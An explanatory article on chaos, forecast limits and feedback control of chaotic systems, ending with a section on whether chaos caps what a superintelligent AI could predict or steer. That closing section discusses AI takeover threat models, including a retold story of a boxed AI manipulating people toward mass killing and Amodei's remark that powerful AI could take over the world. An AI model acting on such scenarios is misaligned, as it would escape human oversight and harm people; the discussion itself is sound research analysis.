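An aggregate can also come from observing one component for a long time. The doubling map, which doubles a number and drops any whole part, shows how this works. Numbers that land between 0.2 and 0.3 come from two intervals half as wide, 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.60 to 0.65. Every other interval also receives numbers from two intervals half its width, so a million starting numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 stay evenly spread after every step, although each number keeps moving.

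A distribution that the motion leaves unchanged in this way is called an invariant distribution. Other starting distributions approach it. For example, numbers packed into an interval a thousandth wide cover the whole range after ten doublings.

The doubling map is also ergodic, which means almost every path, followed for long enough, visits each region in proportion to the invariant distribution. Such a path spends 10% of its steps between 0.2 and 0.3, and its average value is 0.5. An observer who has lost track of the number after 30 steps can still predict these figures. There are unstable exceptions, such as the path that starts at 1/7, goes to 2/7, then 4/7, then back to 1/7, and so has an average of 1/3.

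The stretching that makes the path unpredictable helps make the average predictable, because it removes the influence of earlier values. In the doubling map, the correlation between one value and a later one halves with each step. As a result, the average over n steps typically deviates from one half by 0.5/√n, compared with 0.29/√n for independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Averaging three steps of the map for every independent number therefore gives about the same accuracy. Over 10,000 steps, the map's average is usually within 0.005 of one half.

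Other systems take much longer to settle. *Natural variability and chaos* (2014) plotted running averages for Lorenz's convection model and found that they still varied widely when each covered more than 100 oscillations. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) describes a Galton board with traps that hold some balls for a while. The balls form a bell curve only if the board is long enough to give them time to enter and escape the traps. Someone who watches an ergodic system too briefly may therefore get the wrong statistics.

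Researchers usually estimate long-run statistics by computer, even though rounding errors soon push the computed path away from the intended one. *How chaotic is chaos?* explains that the results can still be useful because the computed path stays close to an exact path whose starting state and equation constants are slightly different. The statistics are right if that exact path is typical, but it may not be typical. For example, when a binary computer runs the doubling map, every starting number eventually reaches 0, so the computed average is 0 instead of the one half that a typical path gives.

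The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Modeling chaos using machine learning emulators* describes training AI models to match a chaotic system's long-run statistics as well as its next few steps. Models trained this way reproduced those statistics even when the training data were noisy.

### Climate and weather

In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) defined climate as the statistics of the weather over a long but finite period. He distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. A prediction of the first kind describes how those statistics will change from one period to the next, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the second kind describes how they would differ under changed conditions. His example was a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

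Later writers often use "first kind" more broadly, for any forecast that starts from the present state, such as a weather forecast. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses the term for forecasting the state of Lorenz's convection model at a single later moment.

A tilted Galton board shows why the second kind of prediction doesn't require following individual paths. If the tilt raises the chance of a bounce to the right from 50% to 55%, the balls land half a bin further right on average. With 10,000 balls, chance typically shifts the average by only 0.016 of a bin, so the effect of the tilt is easy to see even though nobody can predict where any particular ball will land.

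Extra carbon dioxide changes the conditions of the climate in a similar way. It slows the escape of heat to space, so the Earth warms until the outgoing heat again balances the incoming sunlight. This warming doesn't depend on which storms occur. Its size is still uncertain, partly because clouds respond to it. If a model gets that response wrong, averaging over more years of simulated weather won't correct the error.

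The first kind of climate prediction has limits more like those of weather forecasting. Lorenz pointed out that averaging cannot make an irregular series regular, so climate averages eventually become unpredictable too. But different averages may have different horizons. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead, for example, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead. Slowly changing parts of the system, such as sea surface temperature, can extend these horizons. Lorenz noted that an excellent forecast for the next century is that the next ice age will not have begun.

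But slow changes make the second kind of prediction harder. If the next decade is predictable because the oceans start out unusually warm, it is not a typical decade. A simulation meant to show the effect of carbon dioxide then has to run well beyond that decade, or its average will partly reflect the starting state.

### Turning an ensemble into a probability

Mu, Duan and Qin (2025), in *Disillusionment and rebirth*, credit the discovery of chaos with shifting meteorologists' aim from perfect prediction towards measuring a forecast's uncertainty. An ensemble forecast measures this uncertainty by running a model many times. If it rains in London on Thursday in 15 out of 50 runs, the forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain.

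The weather on one Thursday cannot show whether a 30% chance of rain was right. But if a forecaster gives a 30% chance on 1,000 days, it should rain on about 300 of them, give or take 14 if the days are independent. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of all days, someone who announces 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

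(p − o)²

where p is the announced probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Always announcing 30% gives a score of 0.21. Suppose another forecaster announces 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and is calibrated for both. That forecaster scores 0.17, which is better, because 0 is perfect.

Probabilities also become less informative beyond the prediction horizon. Suppose an observer of the doubling map knows only that the number starts between 0.30 and 0.31. After five steps it is between 0.60 and 0.92, so it is certainly in the upper half of the range from 0 to 1. After six steps, the chance that it is in the upper half drops to 53%, and later it approaches the long-run frequency of 50%. A forecast of 50% is then calibrated, but anyone could make it without measuring the starting number.

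Real ensembles often give too narrow a range of outcomes, because all the runs can share the same faults. Forecasters correct for this by comparing past forecasts with what happened. The correction works only if the errors keep following the same pattern.

### When aggregates are unpredictable

Adding more components does not remove an error that they all share. If a Galton board has a slight tilt that nobody has noticed, and balls bounce right 51% of the time, their average position shifts by a tenth of a bin. That is about six times the chance variation for 10,000 balls, and dropping more balls does not reduce it. In general, if every pair of components has a correlation ρ, the average of N of them has a typical deviation of

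s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As N grows, only the first term remains. With a correlation of only 0.01, the average of a million components is no steadier than that of 100 independent ones.

*Non-Gaussian statistics in static and dynamic Galton Boards* (Shah, Shishir and colleagues, 2024) calculates what happens when someone shakes the board from side to side. The shaking shifts each ball by an amount that depends on when it entered. If balls enter steadily, their shifts differ, which widens the pile. By the same equations, balls that all enter at once shift together, so a forecaster who doesn't know when they entered cannot predict where the centre of the pile will be.

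Predicting averages also requires that the system have only one possible set of statistics. Heninger and Johnson call chaos multistable if it can behave in statistically different ways depending on how it starts. Lorenz's example was a rotating pan of water, heated unevenly to imitate the atmosphere. Under some conditions, the pan has more than one possible "climate", and chance may determine which one it settles into. An ensemble can estimate the odds of each, but an average over all the runs may describe a flow that never occurs. The same problem arises without chaos. *Multistability and unpredictability* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2024) gives examples of systems with several possible outcomes, from tossed coins to black holes.

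Heninger and Johnson call chaos non-stationary if its statistics change unpredictably over time. The Earth's magnetic field is a plausible example. Turbulence in the liquid outer core makes the field reverse about every 500,000 years, according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). But during the Cretaceous, the field went nearly 40 million years without a reversal, so a forecast based on the average rate would have failed badly. Geologists have not settled whether the core's behaviour changed by itself or because of slow changes in the mantle above it.

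The human brain may have both problems. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that small networks of neurons can switch rapidly between chaotic states with different statistics.

Changes in a system's statistics can sometimes be predicted. Quanta Magazine reports that machine learning has predicted tipping points in standard examples of non-stationary systems, and some features of their behaviour afterwards. However, Panda could not reliably predict such changes for a model food chain. Heninger and Johnson say that some patterns survive even in complicated chaos, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. They think a superintelligence might find more of these patterns than people have.

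Averages are also hard to predict when a few rare events contribute most of the total. Magnitude 7 earthquakes are about a tenth as common as magnitude 6 earthquakes, but each releases about 32 times as much energy, so together they release about three times as much. The number of moderate earthquakes is fairly steady from year to year, but the total energy released depends heavily on whether a very large one occurs.

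Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, and in extreme cases they have no finite average. Shah and colleagues found an example in an idealised Galton board of unlimited height. If the strength with which the pegs scatter the balls varies in a certain way, and a steady force pushes the balls to one side, both the average position and the variance are infinite. The running average of the balls' positions would then never settle, however many balls someone dropped.

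Even a very steady average can be the starting point of a chaotic process. AI Impacts similarly argues that small-scale interactions average out only if the system is not chaotic at the scale of averaging. Small differences in pressure die away in a sealed flask, but in moving air the flow can amplify them, much as it amplified thermal noise in the shell model of turbulence.

Knowing a total also reveals little about the components. Even if someone knew that exactly 2,461 of the 10,000 balls would land in the middle bin of the Galton board, each ball would still have a 24.6% chance of being one of them. The total is enough to decide how large to make the bin, but it doesn't help identify which balls will land there.

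The unpredictability of individual paths matters most when a small difference between components decides a large event. If an imaginary line divides a litre of air in half, each side contains 50% of the molecules to within about one part in 10¹¹, yet nobody can predict which side will have slightly more a minute from now. If an extremely precise device rang a bell whenever the left side had more, the bell would be as unpredictable as a coin toss. Similarly, forecasters may know roughly how many lightning strikes a dry forest will get in a summer, but a large fire can depend on where a single one lands.

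## Can a system that cannot be predicted still be controlled?

Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but most people can keep one upright on their palm. They watch which way it starts to tip and move their hand underneath it. They only need to predict the broom's motion for the fraction of a second until their hand moves again. Engineers call this feedback control, which means steering a system by repeatedly measuring it and correcting small deviations.

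Repeated measurements make a large difference on the doubling map's unstable path, which alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose an observer can measure the number to within 0.001. If the number starts that close to 1/3 and nobody interferes, it could be almost anywhere after nine steps. But if the observer measures how far the number is from the path after every step and subtracts that amount, only the measurement error remains, and the next step doubles it to at most 0.002. The number therefore stays within 0.002 of the path for as long as the observer continues, and no correction is larger than 0.003.

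In general, let ε be the measurement error, τ the time between corrections, and u the largest deviation the controller can undo. Control is possible if

ε e^(λτ) < u, or τ < (1/λ) ln(u/ε)

The horizon formula applies here too, but the forecast only has to last until the next correction. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott and Spano, 1995) describes the paradox that the sensitivity of chaotic systems prevents long-range prediction but lets people control them with tiny pushes.

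### Holding a chaotic system on a regular path

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced the standard method, which makes a chaotic system stay on one of its unstable periodic orbits. These are repeating paths, like the one between 1/3 and 2/3, and a chaotic system typically has infinitely many of them. Without control, the system keeps passing close to each orbit and then leaving.

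1. Record one measurable quantity, such as a voltage, for long enough to see the system's typical behaviour. The controller does not need the equations. If we note the state only once per cycle, the simplest repeating path appears as a single point.
2. Choose the repeating path that gives the best performance. Past near-approaches show in which directions the system moves towards this path, in which it moves away, and how fast.
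3. Change an adjustable setting slightly and measure how far the path shifts.
4. Wait until the system comes close to the path by itself. An ergodic system eventually will.
5. Once per cycle, adjust the setting so that the system's next pass falls on a line along which it approaches the path without help.

The size of the adjustment follows from a short calculation. Let y be the system's distance from the path in the unstable direction, and let Λ be the factor by which this distance grows in one cycle. If changing the setting by p shifts the path by gp, the distance after the next cycle is

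y_next = gp + Λ(y − gp)

Setting this to zero gives

p = Λy / ((Λ − 1)g)

For example, suppose distances double each cycle and the system is 0.01 to the right of the path. The controller shifts the path 0.02 to the right, so the system is now 0.01 to the left of the path. The next cycle doubles that gap to 0.02, which puts the system where the path was originally. The controller can then return the setting to normal.

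Smaller adjustments mean a longer wait, because the system has to come closer to the path before they are strong enough to keep it there. Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example of chaos. By their formula, making the largest allowed adjustment ten times smaller makes the average wait about fifteen times longer. If noise is always weak enough, the system stays near the path, but an occasional strong kick can knock it away. It then moves chaotically until it happens to come close again.

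A controller can also shorten the wait by nudging the system towards the path. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, reported the first experiment in which small nudges quickly steered a chaotic system from an arbitrary state to a chosen one.

Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can even be an advantage for a designer. Small adjustments to a chaotic system can make it follow any of many different repeating paths, and the operator can switch between them without rebuilding anything. Adjustments of the same size change a regular system's behaviour only slightly.

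### A ribbon that kept time for 64 hours

William Ditto and his colleagues first applied the method in a laboratory in 1990 (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000, *The control of chaos*). They used a metal ribbon 10 cm long and 0.025 mm thick, clamped upright at its base. The ribbon's stiffness depends strongly on the magnetic field around it. A field oscillating 0.85 times per second made the ribbon sway chaotically, and a light sensor measured the ribbon's position once per cycle of the field.

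Ditto's group used 2,350 of these measurements to find a path that repeated every cycle. They then adjusted the steady part of the magnetic field each time the ribbon came near that path. These adjustments, of at most 9%, kept the ribbon on the path for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. The group also held the ribbon on a path that repeated every two cycles.

Other laboratories have controlled electronic circuits, chemical reactions and lasers in similar ways. Singer and Bau experimented with a real fluid whose motion reduces to Lorenz's convection equations. They put the fluid in an upright ring, heated the lower half and cooled the upper half. The flow reversed irregularly, as in Lorenz's model. When they varied the heater's power in proportion to a temperature difference across the ring, the chaotic oscillations stopped.

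### Control without a forecast

Some systems can be stabilised by a controller that makes no forecast at all. Kestutis Pyragas proposed pushing a chaotic system in proportion to the difference between its present state and its state one period earlier:

push = K(x(t − T) − x(t))

Here T is the period of the desired path and K sets the strength of the push. The controller needs the value of T, but not the path itself. Once the system repeats, the two states are the same and the push disappears.

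Kapitza's pendulum can be kept upright without measuring its motion. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza studied a pendulum with a stiff rod and a motor that shakes its pivot rapidly up and down. If the shaking is fast enough, the pendulum stands upright above the pivot and returns there after a gentle push.

The shaking makes a leaning pendulum rock slightly. When the pivot accelerates downwards fast enough, it pulls the rod back towards upright, and when it accelerates upwards, it tips the rod further over. The rocking is timed so that the rod leans most when the pull is towards upright. That pull therefore has slightly more leverage and wins on average. For a rod of length L with all the weight at its end, shaken through a distance a on either side of the centre at angular frequency ω, the pendulum stands up if

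a²ω² > 2gL

To stay balanced upside down, a 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves up and down by 1 cm each way needs about 32 shakes per second. In 1993 David Acheson and Tom Mullin used the same method to balance double and triple pendulums, although a double pendulum can move chaotically when it swings freely. The shaking makes the upright position stable, so keeping the pendulum there doesn't require predicting which way it would otherwise fall.

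Controlling the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor, requires fast measurements. Operators use magnets to stretch the plasma vertically because this improves its performance. But if a tall plasma drifts upwards, the magnets pull it further up, and it can hit the wall. Currents in the surrounding metal slow the drift enough for electronics to correct it. In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne by adjusting its 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second.

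A displacement that grows by a factor of 2.7 every two milliseconds grows by only 5% between adjustments that frequent. The coils control the plasma's position, shape and current, but not each eddy of the turbulence inside it, which carries heat outwards.

### Reaching a comet on leftover fuel

Navigators have used the chaos of the three-body problem to send spacecraft further than their fuel would otherwise take them. NASA launched ISEE-3, the International Sun-Earth Explorer 3, in 1978 to study the solar wind. It circled a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth, toward the Sun, where a spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth. Orbits there are unstable, and a small deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 roughly every 23 days. Navigators kept ISEE-3 in place with occasional small thruster burns.

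In 1982 Robert Farquhar and his colleagues began using the same instability to send ISEE-3 elsewhere. A small change in the spacecraft's path grows nearly eightyfold in 100 days, so a gentle push early can replace a much stronger one later. ISEE-3 drifted back towards the Earth and flew past the Moon five times. On the last pass, in December 1983, it came within about 120 km of the surface, and the Moon's gravity threw it out of the Earth–Moon system. In September 1985 it flew through the tail of Giacobini–Zinner and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

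A close pass by the Moon magnifies errors in a spacecraft's course, much as a bounce off a pinball disk magnifies errors in the ball's path. Navigators could plan several passes in a row because they knew the forces on the spacecraft very accurately, tracked it by radio and corrected its course between passes.

### How much information control requires

A controller has to receive information about errors faster than the system magnifies them. Control theorists, including Girish Nair, Robin Evans, Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, made this precise in the early 2000s with the data-rate theorem.

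Suppose a controller knows only that the state lies somewhere in an interval of width w, and each step multiplies distances by Λ. After one step the width is Λw. A push can move this interval but cannot make it narrower, because it moves every possible state by the same amount. Only new information can narrow it. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R parts of the interval, so it reduces the width to Λw/2^R. To stop the uncertainty from growing without limit in the presence of continuing small disturbances, the controller needs

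R > log₂ Λ bits per step

In a linear system with several unstable directions, the controller must receive more bits per time step than the sum of log₂ Λ over those directions, where Λ is the factor by which a deviation grows in one step. If growth is instead given by Lyapunov exponents per second, the minimum rate in bits per second is the sum of the positive exponents divided by ln 2. A chaotic system is approximately linear near a repeating path, so the data-rate theorem also gives the minimum rate for keeping the system on that path.

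In Heninger's pinball game, where each bounce multiplies errors by 5, control takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce. Forecasting 1,000 bounces from the start would require knowing the ball's initial position to about 700 more decimal digits than the final answer needs. A controller uses the same amount of information but receives it a few bits at a time, when each error is large enough to measure.

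The controller would also need a way to act on the ball, which Heninger's fixed disks don't provide. Suppose motors could shift the disks sideways, and a camera measured the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre before each bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk. Moving that disk by less than a millimetre would correct the error, and the ball could stay on its planned path for far more than 12 bounces.

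A controller can also put information into a chaotic system. Boccaletti and colleagues describe an electrical oscillator that produces a seemingly random series of positive and negative voltage peaks. Small pulses can set the sign of each peak, so the circuit can send a message in binary. Like the doubling map, a chaotic system of this kind keeps producing new digits, and a controller can choose them while their effects are still small.

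The theorem rules out some kinds of control. In air, an error in a molecule's path grows about 4,250-fold each nanosecond, so a controller would need 12 bits of information per molecule in that time. Keeping every molecule in a litre of air on a chosen path would require more than 10³² bits per second. By Lloyd's formula, data arriving at that rate would fill the memory capacity of another litre of air in a few nanoseconds. Controlling the pressure is easier because a piston can do it without information about individual molecules.

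### Speed, force and access

Information is useless if the controller cannot act on it soon enough. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react to a tipping broom or pencil, and the pencil falls faster because it is shorter. The next table shows how much a deviation grows before the controller can correct it. The plasma, spacecraft and weather intervals are examples of how often someone could measure the system and respond.

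| System | Time for a deviation to grow 2.7-fold | Time between corrections | Growth between corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm pencil on its end | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 7-fold |
| 1.2 m broom on its end | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 2-fold |
| Tokamak plasma, example above | 2 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.05-fold |
| Spacecraft near ISEE-3's first orbit | 23 days | 30 days | 3.7-fold |
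| Large weather systems, if errors double daily | 1.4 days | 6 hours | 1.2-fold |

When a system changes faster than its controller can calculate, the controller has to start calculating each nudge earlier. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, adapted the method of Ott and colleagues to calculate each nudge one or more cycles before applying it. This gives the controller more time, but measurement errors grow during the extra cycles, so the measurements have to be more accurate.

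A controller also needs to be able to push the system in the right direction. In an experiment on rabbit heart muscle, researchers could use an electrical pulse to make a beat come early, but not to delay one. They still made the irregular beats follow a repeating pattern.

The controller must also know how the system will respond to a push. It can learn this by experiment, as Ditto's group did with the ribbon, but the response may change. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a laser whose strongly chaotic green light became steady under control. When the power supplied to the laser changed, the control failed and needed new settings.

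Large systems usually have many unstable directions, so controlling them requires more sensors and more places to intervene. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered the control of patterns in spatially extended systems an open question, and named turbulent flow as a possible application.

### Von Neumann's hope for the weather

People often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the promise that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. The saying comes from *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had heard von Neumann lecture in Princeton around 1950. In Dyson's 2009 retelling, von Neumann spoke of stable and unstable regions of the atmosphere instead of processes. The saying is therefore better evidence of what von Neumann hoped for than of his exact words.

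According to Dyson, von Neumann wanted computers to find the places where a small push would have a large effect. Aeroplanes carrying smoke generators would then fly there and change how much sunlight the air absorbed. Von Neumann expected routine weather control in the 1960s. Lyons (1990) writes in *The Father of Chaos* that many people in the 1950s thought that accurate forecasts months ahead were only a matter of time and that control would come next.

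Dyson blamed the failure on von Neumann's not knowing about chaos. A small push, he wrote, usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable motion into another. This is a good objection to a single push, but a weaker one to repeated pushes guided by new measurements, which kept Ditto's ribbon on its path for days. Chaos alone therefore doesn't rule out von Neumann's plan, which also depends on whether anyone can measure the atmosphere well enough and push it hard enough.

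Early attempts at weather control, such as hurricane seeding, relied on neither chaos nor feedback. In September 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther to freeze its clouds, and another aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eye. The result encouraged Project STORMFURY, a long US programme of hurricane seeding. As Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) note in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, the programme never confirmed a robust effect. Unseeded hurricanes went through similar changes, so researchers could not tell whether the silver iodide had done anything.

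### Steering Lorenz's model

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) revived the idea of using chaos itself for control. They used Lorenz's three convection equations, whose solutions form two wings, one for each direction of flow, and tried to keep the flow in one wing. One run of the equations stood in for nature, and the controller received only noisy measurements of that run's state every eight time steps.

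After each measurement, the controller made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. In one version, the forecasts covered about the next four loops. If any forecast switched wings, the controller used the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not to choose a direction for its nudges. It then applied a small nudge at each of the next seven steps. Random nudges did not work. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) reports that the controlled flow stayed in the same wing at least 80% of the time.

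Miyoshi and Sun emphasise that each nudge was less than 3% of the measurement error, but the nudges can add up. In their illustrated example, each nudge was 0.05, so seven in the same direction would total 0.35. That is about as large as the controller's uncertainty about the state, which was about 0.32 after it combined measurements with forecasts.

A single push much smaller than the uncertainty about a system's state shifts the odds of later outcomes only slightly, because the system could already be in many states that differ by more than the push. Pushing earlier gives the effect more time to grow, but any uncertainty in the same direction grows just as fast. Small pushes can work if the controller repeats them and learns from new measurements in between.

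Most of the follow-up studies used similarly simple models. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) prevented extreme events by applying small nudges to a chaotic system they observed only partially. Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025) returned to the three-variable model to compare Miyoshi and Sun's approach with model predictive control, a standard engineering method in which a controller plans several actions ahead, carries out the first and then plans again.

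Yohei Sawada combined these approaches in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024). Forecasters already adjust a model's state to agree with observations. Sawada's controller treats the desired future as an observation and calculates the smallest change to the present state that would lead to it. Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting states in a similar way, but a weather controller would have to change the air itself.

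### A simulated cyclone

Sawada and colleagues then tried the method on a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone that covered an area 2,000 km across with a grid spacing of 5 km. Every hour for three days, the controller chose places where removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air should weaken the storm. It based each choice on 100 one-hour forecasts and could act only within 500 km of the eye. It aimed to raise the pressure at the centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, because a higher central pressure usually means weaker winds.

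The six experiments differed in how many places the controller could change at once, and the storm weakened in all but the most restricted one. The successful interventions removed vapour about 250 km from the centre, which reduced the condensation that powers the storm near its eye. Some covered less than 1,000 square km at a time. An earlier study of cooling the sea surface had concluded that weakening a cyclone would require cooling about 100,000 square km.

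Even the smaller interventions would mean removing about 0.5 grams of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, or nearly 300,000 tonnes of water across an area of 1,000 square km. Sawada and colleagues suggest that a thin chemical film on the sea might have a similar effect, since such films have cut evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions. Nobody knows whether one would survive under a cyclone or what it would do to marine life. Ships or aircraft would also have to keep moving as the controller updated its plan.

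The controller had other advantages it would not have in a real storm. It received accurate hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity from every second grid point. Its forecasts also came from the same model as the simulated storm, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model wrongly predicts the storm's response. Sawada and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to show that cyclones can be controlled, and they left the method's overall success rate to later work.

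Strong interventions can also push a model beyond the conditions it can handle. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) tested changes to a single grid cell in a simulation of real weather. Some of the larger changes were so physically inconsistent that the simulation failed.

For weather control, applying enough force is probably harder than acting quickly enough. Large weather systems change slowly enough for a controller to measure and respond several times a day, but they contain a huge mass of air. Suppose the wind over an area 1,000 km square is uncertain by 1 metre per second, and the goal is to change it by that amount. The air above that area weighs about 10 trillion tonnes. Even if it were still at first, setting it moving at 1 metre per second would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ joules, roughly the energy of a one-megatonne nuclear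 bomb. A controller could use less energy by acting on a smaller area or by triggering energy already stored in the air, as the simulated cyclone experiment did. But errors grow faster in smaller areas, so the controller would need more detailed measurements and have less time to use them.

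## What do these limits imply for claims that AI could forecast and steer events?

Steering a cyclone would take enormous force, but people who worry about advanced AI usually imagine it steering things that require less force, such as a company, a laboratory or a single person. Heninger and Johnson studied chaos because they thought it might limit what even a superintelligence could do in such cases. Their critics mostly accept the physics but doubt that we can infer much from it about how powerful an AI could be.

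### What each side claims

Heninger and Johnson's argument is about headroom, the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill possible. AI Impacts gives tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball as examples. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. Pinball has little headroom, or what Heninger and Johnson call a low ceiling, because nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

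Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos lets us prove that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling. Where success depends on forecasting a chaotic system beyond its prediction horizon, more intelligence brings little improvement. They do not claim that intelligence becomes useless, and they admit that proofs are much harder for messy systems like brains than for simple ones like pinball. The argument matters for scenarios in which a hostile AI tries to take control from humanity, because people would be at less of a disadvantage if they are already near the ceiling on the skills that would decide the conflict.

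The argument from chaos works best against a story that AI Impacts retells. An AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with factories building tiny machines that kill everyone. Chaos rules out planning this in advance, because the chain would pass through some system whose response nobody can predict. But AI Impacts could not find a written example of the story and says that few people's views depend on it.

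The best-known writers who warn about superintelligence compare it with people, which doesn't require it to predict everything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, argued in 2008 that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds.

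In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon. He listed five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, constraints imposed by humans, and the laws of physics. He gave chaos as an example of intrinsic complexity, writing that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict the three-body problem only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. He still rejected the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

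Amodei's later writing keeps the limits but emphasizes the danger more. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his earlier definition of powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies and working 10 to 100 times faster than a human, though the physical world's response time might slow it down. He wrote that such a "country of geniuses" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The power he describes comes from numbers, speed and skill, so it is compatible with a short prediction horizon.

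Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith drew a much stronger conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argued that an AI that equals human intelligence is impossible, because human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that a computer could run.

Whether chaos supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on how accurate the model has to be. It does if the model must match one brain's behaviour exactly, but a machine could be intelligent without behaving exactly like any particular person. Weather forecasting is a counterexample if the model only has to be useful. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and models that leave out every eddy smaller than a few kilometres still give useful forecasts ten days ahead.

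### Playing pinball without long forecasts

Heninger inferred from his 12-bounce limit that a pinball player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also explained how professionals play consistently well. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They try to keep it out of the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

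Catching the ball removes the error built up since the last shot, so the player only has to predict the ball's path from each shot until it returns. If the chance of losing the ball on each shot is p, play lasts 1/p shots on average. The figures in the table are based on an assumed rate of one shot every four seconds.

| Chance of losing the ball on each shot | Average length of play |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 80 seconds |
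| 1 in 100 | 7 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.6 days |

A player who becomes ten times less likely to lose the ball plays for ten times as long, but in Heninger's idealised game, launching the ball ten times more precisely adds only 1.4 bounces.

More precise aim can help a real player more than the table suggests. Suppose a shot loses the ball whenever the aim is off by more than twice the player's current typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about once in 22 shots. Halving the typical error reduces it to about once in 16,000 shots, which extends play from a minute and a half to nearly 18 hours. Real players would gain less than this, because an occasional bad bounce can lose the ball no matter how well they aim.

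Some critics claim that expert pinball players can play for days without losing a ball, limited only by fatigue, but they cite no recorded game. At 15 shots a minute, two days of play would take about 43,000 shots in a row without losing the ball, which seems unlikely on an ordinary machine. The critics need only a ten-minute game, though, which takes 150 shots. The ball bounces at least once on most of those shots, so the total is still far more than 12 bounces.

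Heninger's inference therefore depends on the premise that the player has to predict the ball's path through the chaotic region. This holds in his idealised game, where the player launches the ball and can only watch. Someone who must bet on a roulette number before the wheel spins, or choose a dry day for a wedding three months ahead, also has to predict the outcome. The premise fails when the player can wait and respond, or can reach the goal without predicting the path. For example, a player who only wanted a high score could open the machine and change the number on the display.

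Rock-paper-scissors shows how much responding can help. Nobody can reliably predict the choice of an opponent who picks at random, but researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins every time. It uses a high-speed camera to detect which shape the human hand is starting to form, then forms the winning shape within a few thousandths of a second. This is cheating under the usual rules, but it requires no forecast of the person's choice.

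A single, very weak push to a chaotic system shifts the odds of an outcome only slightly unless the controller keeps measuring and correcting. Even if the flap of a butterfly's wings could prevent a hurricane, the controller would still have to work out which flap would do it. Some of Heninger and Johnson's critics therefore go too far in the other direction when they argue that sensitivity to small changes makes a chaotic system easy to steer with arbitrarily weak pushes.

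### A system that answers and a system that acts

AI researchers distinguish oracles, which only answer questions, from agents, which act to achieve goals. Limits on prediction affect oracles most directly. Greater intelligence will not let an oracle reliably predict where a hurricane will come ashore in two months. An agent whose goal is to protect a city from hurricanes can still strengthen buildings, watch the weather and move people when a storm approaches.

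The difference depends on the question as well as on the system. Someone could instead ask an oracle for a plan to protect the city, and the plan could include instructions to keep measuring and adjusting. Whoever followed it would then supply the feedback. An oracle's answers can also change what people do, so even a system with no robots or internet access may influence events. Amodei's definition of powerful AI more clearly includes steering, because it describes a system that carries out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself.

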